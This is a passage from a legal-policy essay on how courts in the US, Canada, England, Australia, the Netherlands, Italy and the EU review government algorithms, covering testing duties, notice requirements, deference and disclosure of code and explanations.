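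Much of this overlaps with the Dossier, but Cobbe and colleagues put more emphasis on the system in use. Their records would include the data used in a particular decision, what the model inferred from it and what an official then did. One of the 6,000 might discover that the system had treated an old medical report as current. That discovery would help her case more than a good audit of the whole program would hurt it. They also warn against recording everything, because a huge file can hide a problem as well as a missing one can. Records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who use them.

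### Courts that required testing

Courts in Canada and England have ruled against public bodies for failing to test their tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. A statute requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible.

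In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged the federal prison service's use of five risk-assessment tools. His expert witness thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, but could not say whether the difference was slight or serious. A 7–2 majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that Ewert only had to show that the service had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the scores were accurate, not that they were wrong. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had tested some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five. The government argued that the tools were more objective than clinical judgment. Justice Wagner replied that if their value came from scientific validation, there was all the more reason to check them. To keep using them, the service would at least have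 to research whether they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken the law, eighteen years after his first complaint. The declaration did not invalidate any decision about his security level or parole, which he would have to challenge separately. His constitutional claims failed, partly because he had to show that using the tools had no rational connection to the service's aims, and doubt about their accuracy was not enough to show this. In dissent, Justice Rowe read the statute as requiring the service to keep accurate records of the scores. He also thought that granting a declaration bypassed ordinary judicial review and the deference that comes with it.

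The English case concerned police in South Wales, who used cameras and software to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The cameras may have scanned about 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, argued among other things that the force had neglected its duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider the need to eliminate discrimination. He did not claim that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal accepted his argument about the duty in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), because the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased.

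The force pointed out that a person checked every match before officers stopped anyone. The judges answered that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers. The supplier said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women, but it would not release the training data. The judges thought the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but held that the force still had to meet its own duty, which it could not delegate.

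The force also relied on a constable who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. In his figures, 82 percent of the alerts for women were false, against 66 percent of those for men. The difference may reflect bias, or only that the watchlists contained few women. To measure bias, the force needed to know how many men and women walked past the cameras, but it had deleted that data to protect their privacy. There were 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men, so women were more likely than men to trigger a false alert only if they made up less than about 40 percent of the crowd.

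The judges in *Bridges* declined to choose between the experts who disagreed about the software and considered only whether the force had made proper inquiries. Caputo wants courts to take much the same approach. *Ewert* and *Bridges* support him in that they show a court can rule against an agency for not testing, at least where a statute creates a duty to inquire. But neither court held that testing would have earned the agency the presumption in its favor that he also proposes. American claimants usually have no comparable statute and would probably have to argue under *State Farm* that an agency that never tested its software had ignored an important aspect of the problem.

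### Instructions that claimants cannot enforce

Canada's federal government already requires some of what Caputo proposes. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use, and update it when the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that a significant modification calls for a new assessment, which is close to Caputo's rule on material changes. The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

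A court probably cannot enforce Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as law, since the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls it a "policy instrument". Breaking it could still count against a department. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court treated an immigration officer's departure from ministerial guidelines as a sign that the decision was unreasonable, and a judge might treat a missing impact assessment the same way. However, the missing assessment would not show that the system was wrong about the applicant.

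The American equivalent is OMB memorandum M-25-21, the April 2025 directive on high-impact AI. Its minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Courts do not generally let private parties sue to enforce this kind of White House instruction to agencies. A claimant could cite a breach as evidence that the agency had acted arbitrarily, but the agency could reply that the memorandum is a matter of internal management. Caputo wants the Dossier to have a statutory basis so that courts can enforce it. Brookings found that most deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information, which suggests that agencies do not reliably follow the instructions on their own.

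### Captured auditors and more procedure

Caputo admits that an agency's own auditors may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots. He relies on outside bodies to correct for this, but some of those are not very independent either. OMB, one of his candidates for the central review, also told agencies to "accelerate" their use of AI. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. And in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal, so Congress would find it hard to create an executive-branch auditor that a president could not control. The GAO is better placed because it works for Congress, though it would need more technical staff.

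Suppliers can also gain power over an agency that depends on them, and may then resist tests that would expose their product's limits. Caputo proposes contracts that guarantee audit rights, access to data and the ability to change supplier, and wants the government to build its own systems for the most sensitive work. He also argues that people can check auditors against results. If an audit reports that a system wrongly refuses 3 percent of eligible people and a benchmark sample suggests 10 percent, something is wrong with the audit. This check is a good one as long as somebody outside the agency controls the sample.

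The other main objection is that the Dossier adds procedure, when much of Caputo's own article is about how procedure has slowed government down. He describes a revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles that took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. Agencies might respond to deference to audit by writing enormous Dossiers to satisfy judges.

Caputo replies that agencies, courts and Congress will have to adopt AI through the procedures they already have, so reform has to start there. He expects audits to be cheaper than existing paperwork, because one audit can serve every case a system decides and agencies can automate much of the testing. He also hopes that better ways to inspect a model's reasoning, and to use AI to check other AI, will eventually make some procedures unnecessary. He accepts that this depends on technical progress that may stall.

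His argument depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems it covers. He says the proposal fails if a system that is twice as complex costs twice as much to audit, because the Dossier would then be just another layer of procedure.

The frequency of updates may matter as much as complexity. A $2 million audit spread over 200,000 claims adds $10 to the cost of each. If the supplier makes four material changes a year and each one needs a full audit, the added cost rises to $40 per claim. An agency with a tight budget might then put off correcting a known error, or describe a material change as minor, to avoid the expense.

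## Whether an algorithm's output is a finding of fact, a policy choice or a reading of the law

Caputo's presumption would cover the "technical components" of an agency's action, but code that looks technical can settle a question of law. After *Loper Bright*, US federal judges defer to agencies on facts and policy but not on law. Agencies therefore have a reason to present their software as finding facts, and challengers to present it as interpreting the statute.

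The label also affects how the agency must adopt the software. Before making a binding rule, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. It can skip this for a rule that only interprets a statute or organizes the agency's own work. An agency that calls its formula an interpretation may therefore avoid consultation, but a judge will then read the statute independently. If it calls the formula a policy choice, it can expect deference but may have had to consult the public first. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts rules about benefits and grants from this requirement. The Department of Health and Human Services voluntarily gave up that exemption in 1971 but took it back in 2025, so a claimant may have to find a duty to consult in the program's own statute or in state law.

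### One formula, three kinds of decision

Ruth's formula raises questions of law, policy and fact. It gives hours for daily tasks and tube feeding, but none for someone to sit with her at night in case the tube blocks. Whether "care" in her statute includes that kind of watching is a question of law, because it depends on what the legislature meant. The formula's figures of 14, 6 and 18 are policy choices. Officials could have chosen 5 or 7 hours per task without contradicting the statute, and a court would ask only whether they had considered the relevant factors and explained the figure. Whether Ruth needs full help with dressing is a question of fact, which a nurse can answer by observing her.

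A policy choice can become a legal error if it is extreme enough. If the agency changed the 6 to zero, a person who could not wash, dress or move without help would get the same 14 hours as someone who needed no help with those tasks. A judge could well hold that no reading of "reasonably necessary" allows this.

The mistake in Ruth's case came from the programmer's decision about what a truthful answer would mean, although it looked like a factual error. The tribunal treated the dispute as factual, so its members checked the answers. If they had treated it as a dispute about the agency's rule, they would have compared the program with the manual.

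Some questions are harder to classify, such as whether 32 hours is "reasonably necessary" for Ruth. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted a federal labor board's conclusion that newsboys who sold papers on the street were "employees". In *Loper Bright*, the Court described decisions like this as "cabined to factbound determinations". An agency could argue that Ruth's hours are also a factbound determination and deserve deference. That argument would be good if an official had weighed her circumstances, but it is weaker for a formula that gives the same number to everyone with the same answers, because that works more like a general rule.

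A statistical model may contain no written definition of need. The developers' choice of what to predict is then the closest thing to a reading of the law. The designer of the Arkansas care algorithm looked for the factors that best explained differences in the cost of care. A claimant could argue that a statute promising people the care they need does not let an agency measure cost instead of need, and a judge could decide that point without understanding the statistics.

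Whether an output is classed as fact, policy or law matters more in Australia than in Canada. Canadian courts normally defer on all three, while Australian courts do not defer on questions of law but usually leave factual mistakes alone. The distinction between law and fact helped the people who challenged Robodebt, because averaging their income was an error of law as well as a poor way to estimate what they had earned.

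### Nine hundred rules that nobody adopted

Programmers often have to interpret a rule to code it. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), found that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. Her evidence includes notes the state issued when it corrected the system. One incorrect rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Another denied Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility". Some mistakes favored claimants, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

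Colorado made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions during this period. Caseworkers had to enter fictitious data to get around the errors, and the state took years to correct the cancer rule even after newspapers reported it.

An agency can also change who gets a benefit without coding any rule about eligibility. Florida law allowed relatives to apply on a child's behalf, but in 2005 the state's online application did not include them in its menu of statuses. The online form was the only way to apply, and caseworkers could not override the menu.

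Citron argues that these systems combine rulemaking with individual decisions without following the safeguards for either. The public cannot see or debate the coded rule, and a claimant's hearing is unlikely to expose it, because hiring an expert to explain the program would cost too much for one case. She also warns that agencies may come to prefer policies that are easy to code. In Massachusetts, information technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

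Calling a coding error a rule does not always help the claimant. Colorado's cancer rule contradicted the statute, so it was unlawful whether or not the state had consulted anyone, and an agency would be unlikely to ask a court to defer to it. The rule was difficult to challenge because it was hard to find.

Citron's argument is stronger when a regulation is vague and the programmer has to fill a gap. Suppose a regulation allows a deduction for "regular" medical expenses, and the programmer counts an expense as regular if it occurs in three of the past four months. An official could lawfully have chosen that definition, but the programmer chose it instead. Caseworkers fill such gaps too, as Citron acknowledges, but one caseworker may accept a bill that another would reject. The programmer's definition applies to every claimant in the state from the day the software goes live, which makes it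 much more like a rule.

### What Arkansas left out of its notice

Arkansas adopted a rule for its care algorithm but gave the public little notice of it. Chief Justice Kemp (2017), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, described a 242-page packet that the agency issued in August 2015. The notice at the front announced that two programs would merge and that the rate for personal care would rise from $4.19 to $4.50 per 15 minutes. The algorithm appeared in the proposed rule and the manual, but not in the notice. In December an official wrote to recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". Officials also did not mention the new method when they asked a legislative subcommittee to approve the rule.

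The agency had decided how many hours a week went with each of the program's 23 tiers, from 6 to 81. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all life activities, went from 56 hours to 32. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, by May 2016 the change had reduced hours for 47 percent of recipients and increased them for 43 percent.

The nurses' assessments were findings of fact, and the hours attached to each tier were a policy choice. Whether the agency could treat the tier as the final word on a person's needs was arguably a question of law. The plaintiffs did not have to win on any of these points, because they relied on a state statute that invalidates a rule unless the agency has substantially complied with the notice requirements. The Arkansas Supreme Court agreed that they would probably succeed and upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. It did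 not consider whether the formula measured need properly.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that in May 2018 the trial judge barred it from using the formula for anyone in the state until it had properly adopted the rule. The agency then adopted the same formula again as an emergency rule, without consulting the public, and the judge held it in contempt. The state supreme court reversed the contempt order in 2019. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the majority held that the agency had used a valid emergency procedure and so had not disobeyed the judge.

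Kemp dissented because he thought the agency had presented no evidence of an emergency. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes him as writing that the agency "appears to have circumvented" the 2018 order.

The duty to consult therefore gave the plaintiffs time, and perhaps some political influence, but not a better formula. After recipients complained in September 2018, two legislative committees recommended against approving the readopted rules, and a legislator quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette credited the recipients' "intense pressure". An agency that gives proper notice can still adopt the formula it originally wanted, and a court would then have to consider whether the formula itself was lawful and reasonable.

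### Software that limits an official's reasons

Arkansas treated its algorithm as a rule, but Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that software can amount to a rule even when it calculates nothing and an official makes the decision. The main example is eCAT, which Social Security examiners must use for initial disability decisions. Its screens and required fields take examiners through the five steps in the regulations, and it produces the written explanation that judges later read. If the software has no place for a lawful line of reasoning, that reasoning will not appear in the explanation, and a court cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to use it.

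Talbert mentions a change that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" basing a decision on one entry in the agency's table of medical and vocational rules, the kind of table the Supreme Court approved in *Heckler v. Campbell*. This is not very strong evidence that examiners lost a lawful choice. If they had been using the entry by accident, the change may only have prevented mistakes.

A better example comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk-assessment software could make about people in detention. One study that Talbert cites estimated that the change halved the number of releases. An agency that made such a change in a written policy would normally have to explain it, and it is hard to see why a change made in software should be different.

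Talbert would require consultation only if officials had to use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, its design ruled out lawful lines of reasoning across many cases, and its output became part of the record that courts review. Not every software update would therefore need consultation. Agencies could reply that a tool like eCAT only organizes their work, and that the law exempts procedural rules from consultation. Talbert answers that a tool stops being merely procedural when its design contains value judgments that affect outcomes.

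The test works better for changes to lists of options than for changes to numbers. If Ruth's agency cut the supplement for tube feeding from 18 hours to 3, it would not remove any line of reasoning, but she would lose 15 hours. Talbert treats a material effect on outcomes as a reason for consultation, so the test might be stretched to cover this change. A simpler argument is that the agency would be amending the formula in its manual and should follow whatever procedure it needed to adopt that formula.

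### Which parts a judge now decides independently

Even if an agency adopts a formula properly, *Loper Bright* leaves several legal questions to the judge. In Ruth's case these include what counts as care, whether the statute allows a fixed formula, and how far the agency's discretion extends. The judge may give the agency's reading *Skidmore* weight, but would give very little to a definition that a programmer chose without asking a lawyer. The judge is less likely to overturn the 14, the 6 and the 18, provided the legislature left the method of measurement to the agency.

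Some scholars would end deference on facts as well. They point out that, before the twentieth century, judges treated an agency's findings only as evidence that a challenger could rebut. Miller argues that courts should still defer on facts in cases about "public rights", which include government benefits. Congress can choose whether to create a benefit, so on this view it can also choose how closely courts check the facts on which the benefit depends. Miller adds that *Loper Bright* took as its model the courts of the 1930s, which accepted an agency's factual findings if there was evidence for them. Workload is another reason to defer, since the Social Security Administration alone hears more than 650,000 cases a year, about twice as many as all the federal district courts.

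The argument is persuasive for benefits, but it covers only facts that an agency tribunal has found after a formal hearing, so it would not cover a score that nobody had examined. It is also weaker when the government wants to punish someone. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accused of fraud were entitled to a jury because the Commission was seeking financial penalties. If a federal agency used software to accuse a claimant of fraud and demanded a penalty, as Michigan did with MiDAS, the claimant might be able to argue for the same right.

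### Whether the label changes who wins

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 decisions from the 14 months after *Loper Bright*. It counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the agency's rule for another reason.

| How the court resolved the legal question | Cases | Agency wins |
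|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled it | 5 | 5 (100 percent) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21 percent) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89 percent) |
| The judge chose the best reading of an ambiguous statute | 49 | 27 (55 percent) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57 percent) |

The overall figure is well below the 77 percent that Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found in 2017 for cases decided under *Chevron*, but close to the 56 percent they found under *Skidmore*.

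Because of the gap between 89 percent and 21 percent, Goodwin and Holm advise agencies and their opponents to argue for the label that favors them. But the label may not account for the whole gap, since a judge chooses the label and the winner in the same opinion. A judge who already thinks the agency is right may be readier to find that Congress gave it discretion. In the 49 cases where judges looked for the best reading, considering the *Skidmore* factors made little difference. Agencies won 8 of the 15 cases in which the judge considered them (53 percent) and 19 of the other 34 (56 percent).

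A much longer record of court decisions also suggests that the formal standard matters less than lawyers assume. In *Deference Realities* (2026), Stiglitz used language models to search about 465,000 appeals court decisions and 26,000 Supreme Court decisions, going back to 1875, and found about 28,000 that concerned an agency's reading of a statute. On average, agencies won 58 percent of these cases in the appeals courts and 50 percent in the Supreme Court.

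Agencies' success rate in the appeals courts stayed at around 60 percent after 1937, when courts began to defer more, and after *Chevron* in 1984. If deference helped agencies win, the rate should have risen both times. Stiglitz also compared how the same judges treated the same agencies before and after each change, and found no consistent effect. The Supreme Court results are harder to interpret because the justices choose which cases to hear.

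Deference could have an effect even if agencies' win rate stays steady, because agencies may take more risks when they expect deference. Stiglitz models this by giving each reading of a statute a boldness between 0 and 1, and each judge a limit above which they reject a reading. If the judges' limits are spread evenly over that range, and winning with a bolder reading is worth more to the agency, its best choice is a boldness of 0.5, which half the judges accept.

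If deference led every judge to accept readings up to 0.2 bolder than before, an agency that changed nothing would win 70 percent of the time. But the agency would do better on average by raising its boldness to 0.6, which 60 percent of judges would accept. Its win rate would then rise by 10 points instead of 20, and the smaller increase is harder to detect.

Stiglitz doubts that this accounts for the results, because win rates barely moved even in the first few years after each change, before agencies had much time to adapt. A simpler explanation is workload. A judge has one to four clerks, most of them recent graduates, and cannot examine most agency decisions in detail under any standard. In the few cases judges care strongly about, the doctrine is flexible enough for them to reach the result they want.

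Both studies count disputes about what statutes mean, so they do not measure how often courts accept an agency's facts or policy choices. But if Stiglitz is right about workload, a person challenging an algorithm should look for a point that a judge can check quickly, such as the algorithm's omission from a public notice or an income limit that appears in the code but in no statute. Deciding whether 18 hours is the right supplement for tube feeding would take much longer, and most judges would probably accept that figure whether the parties called it a fact, a policy choice or a reading of the law.

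## Whether the person affected and the court can see enough to test the output

If the code applies an income limit that is in no statute, a judge can spot it only if somebody has obtained the code and found the limit. Agencies and their suppliers often refuse to hand over such material. Even when they hand over some, it may not help the challenger, because different material reveals different faults.

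The inputs are the answers and records about the person that the software used. The logic is the formula or code that turned those inputs into a result. Validation results come from tests of how well the system performs across many cases, and an explanation gives the reason for one person's result.

| Material | Faults it can reveal | What it would have revealed in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A wrong date, a missing diagnosis, somebody else's records | Nothing, because every answer was true |
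| Logic or code | A rule that contradicts the statute or the manual | The line that limited the supplement for tube feeding |
| Validation results | Poor accuracy, overall or for one group | The mistake, if anyone had tested tube-fed people separately |
| Explanation | A mistaken or irrelevant reason | That the program counted her as needing no help with eating |

An explanation would have given Ruth the quickest way to test the output, because her doctor could have answered it in a sentence. But somebody would need the code to confirm that the explanation was true, and an explanation of a complex statistical model may only approximate how the model produced its output.

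### Scores that Houston could not check

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with software called EVAAS and kept the software's code secret, even from the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own.

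Small errors could have serious consequences for a teacher. SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and a result below −2 earned the lowest of five ratings. A teacher with a score of −3 and a standard error of 1.5 would get −2.00 and avoid the lowest rating, but a standard error of 1.49 would lower the result to −2.01 and put the teacher in that category. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

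Magistrate judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go ahead in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). He relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which an appeals court overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Smith thought the teachers were worse off in one respect, because a second laboratory can retest a urine sample without knowing the first one's secrets, but nobody outside SAS could recalculate a score.

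A Houston teacher could not have tested her score by seeing only her own inputs, because the scores depended on one another. Correcting one score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's. The teachers' expert saw only part of the code, though far more than any teacher could, and failed to reproduce the scores.

Smith nevertheless rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were irrational. He separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. On the second question, the Constitution required only a debatable connection between the scores and the district's aim, and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that there was some correlation. Smith also cited a Tennessee ruling on similar software, in which the judge reasoned that a 68 percent confidence level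 must be rational because a civil trial requires only 51 percent.

That reasoning is mistaken, because a 68 percent confidence level does not mean that a rating is right 68 percent of the time. If 1,000 teachers were all exactly average and the errors followed a normal distribution, about 159 of them would be rated below average by chance on Houston's scale, including 23 with the lowest rating.

Full disclosure would have let teachers check the arithmetic, but it would not have changed Smith's ruling on rationality. The parties settled in October 2017, so there was no final judgment (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the national teachers' union, the AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

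### An open formula in Idaho

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the ACLU of Idaho represented adults with developmental disabilities and obtained an injunction that forced Idaho's health and welfare agency to publish the care-budget formula it had called a trade secret.

The formula turned out to be easy to follow. It began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer on an assessment. One claimant, K.C., started with $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 for her age and gained $8,881.87 for her living situation, which came to $30,167.94 before other adjustments. The agency attached each person's calculation to their notice.

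People still could not tell why their budgets had fallen. In a ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Judge Lynn Winmill found that the notice told them only that "several factors may have affected their individual budget". To contest a cut, K.C. would have needed to know what had changed since the year before. Courthouse News reports that the state had reduced its benchmark budget from $54,965 to $24,476, so a person might lose money even if all her answers stayed the same.

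The amounts in the formula were also unreliable. Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the agency estimated them. It started with the records of 3,512 people but could use only 733, or about 21 percent. (Winmill gave the unused share as 66 percent, apparently leaving out the 1,300 records the agency discarded first.) One record showed a budget of $24 million.

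The agency replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant sample. That would be a good answer if the missing records resembled the others, but its own analyst testified that one region was substantially underrepresented. He found this by examining the data behind the formula, and nobody could have found it by reading the formula alone.

The agency had no proper validation results to disclose because it had never checked how many people received too little. It did have a warning sign, since officials had increased 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered individually. People who were badly short of money were probably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so the formula was not necessarily wrong for 62 percent of all budgets. These reconsiderations had ended by the time of Winmill's ruling.

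Some people needed to see the inputs. Assessors scored each person's abilities and behavior in a 20-page booklet, then copied the scores onto worksheets by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The agency let people look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing. The booklet's publisher feared losing sales and thought people might prepare for the questions. Winmill ordered the agency to let claimants use the pages they needed, and suggested a protective order to stop those pages from circulating more widely.

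Winmill went further than Smith did in Houston, holding that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. The claimants could prove this because they could examine the formula, but they still had no agreed replacement. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, so Winmill did not choose a new formula and told the agency to prepare a plan with the claimants' lawyers. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page reports that the state has still not introduced a fair system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

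### A secret score with written warnings

In *State v. Loomis*, a criminal case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him had a report containing scores from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. The corrections department had supplied the disputed score, and the software's developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighted the factors. Although no court was reviewing an agency's decision, Loomis had the same difficulty in testing the score as people who challenge such decisions.

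The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) held that the judge could consider Loomis's COMPAS scores. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. Checking the answers could reveal a wrong number of arrests, but not whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. Wisconsin had not yet validated the tool on its own population, so Loomis had no local test results to rely on.

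The secrecy also affected the court's reasoning about gender. The two sides disagreed over whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court approved the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, without finding out which the software did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that "this court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, file a brief about it.

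Instead of ordering disclosure, the court required written warnings with every score. They tell the sentencing judge that:

- the weights are secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals;
- some studies suggest bias against minorities;
- nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin;
- its makers did not design it for sentencing.

The score also cannot determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence.

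The warnings are honest, but a judge who learns that a score may overstate the risk from Black defendants still does not know whether to reduce the score slightly or ignore it. The limits on the score's use are probably a better protection. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so the ruling is a poor precedent for a case like Ruth's, in which the number effectively determined the outcome.

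The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. That year, the Kansas Court of Appeals held in *State v. Walls* that a defendant must be able to see the full risk assessment used to set his probation conditions. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a challenge to parole decisions, a federal court in New York ordered Northpointe to give the prisoners' expert material about how COMPAS works, under a protective order.

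### Public software with unexplained assumptions

A Dutch case shows that even freely available software can be hard to check. Manure gives off ammonia, which deposits nitrogen on protected bogs and heaths. The government ran a program that allowed some new pollution because it expected the total to fall. Provinces used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen each farm would add. An environmental group challenged the permits of six farms.

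The Raad van State (2017), the Dutch Council of State, found that outsiders could not check the results of AERIUS, although anyone could use it online and the government had published 190 factsheets about it. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, lists some of the gaps. The government had not shown how it estimated the share of farms that would close, and the calculations behind an exemption for small projects were missing. It was also unclear how the forecasts allowed for the fact that ammonia levels in the air had not fallen for some time.

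The Council held that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions completely, promptly and on their own initiative, so that others could assess and contest them. Publishing the code would not have satisfied this duty, because a reader might find in it the percentage of farms expected to close but not the evidence for that figure.

The words "on their own initiative" matter in practice. In a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen, the minister argued that the residents' noise expert could have made an appointment to see the data. The Council rejected this argument because nobody had told the residents that this was possible. An expert also needs the data before the deadline for objections, which can easily pass while an agency considers a request.

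RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, found that AERIUS worked correctly, but that the government had not justified some policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than elsewhere. Software can therefore pass a technical test even if it rests on unexplained choices.

The Dutch Supreme Court adopted the Council's approach in 2018 for automated home valuations used for tax. The nitrogen program itself ended in 2019, when the Council ruled that it broke EU nature law. The Council found that the program allowed pollution based on future improvements that were too uncertain, a flaw that disclosure could not have fixed.

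### Fraud flags that nobody could inspect

In 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. It also would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, so the court could not tell whether the model was fairly simple, as the government said, or used deep learning, as the campaigners who sued suspected.

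The judges held that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. They did not rule on whether SyRI was accurate, because they had no means of judging that. They accepted that governments may use new technology against fraud but, unlike the Wisconsin court, did not approve a system they could not examine. The government did not appeal, so no higher court has considered their reasoning.

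The government reasonably argued that disclosing the indicators would help people avoid them. If low water use suggests that nobody lives at an address, a fraudster can leave a tap running. But people cannot change their age or past income, so this does not justify hiding every indicator. It also does not justify withholding the model from a judge or keeping secret the test results that show how often the flags were wrong.

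### Italian teachers and the duty to be knowable

Italian courts have made the strongest demands. In 2016 the education ministry used software to assign teachers to schools around the country. Some went to provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted. The ministry could not explain why. It offered a teachers' union only a description of the software, but in 2017 a court in Rome ordered it to hand over the source code.

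The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on similar disputes in 2019. In April it held that an algorithm used in an administrative decision must be "knowable". The agency must reveal who made the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it applies and what data it uses. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule it represents. A judge must be able to review everything, including the system's design, the data entry and the validity of the data.

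In December the Council held that a supplier cannot claim confidentiality for its trade secrets, because a company that provides tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. That seems right for a company that chose to bid for the contract, though the rule may raise prices or discourage some bidders. Italy's 2023 public procurement code requires agencies that automate procurement decisions to make the logic knowable.

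These cases involved software that is easy to check. A program that matches teachers to posts applies fixed rules about rankings and preferences, which a lawyer can compare with the ministry's published rules. If a model combines hundreds of variables, its formula may be impossible to translate into a legal rule. An agency might then have to use a simpler model or show by testing that the results comply with the law.

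### An explanation instead of the formula

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, in addition to any rights under the law on public decisions. The main authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

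The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

An explanation like that would have been very useful to Ruth. It might have read: "If the program had counted you as needing full help with eating, you would have received 56 hours." But it would not show whether 18 hours is enough for tube feeding. Such explanations also work less well with a large model, because many different changes might reverse a refusal and the company or agency chooses which to mention. It could accurately tell a claimant that she would have qualified if she were ten years younger, but that gives her nothing to contest unless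 the law forbids using age.

The explanation may also be untrue. The Vienna court that referred the case worried about this, and its expert wanted the company to provide other people's scores from the six months before and after, so that the woman could check whether it had treated her consistently. The scores were those people's personal data, and the company also claimed trade secrecy. The EU Court ruled that the company must give any material it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the woman may see. Austria could not bar access in advance in every case involving a trade secret.

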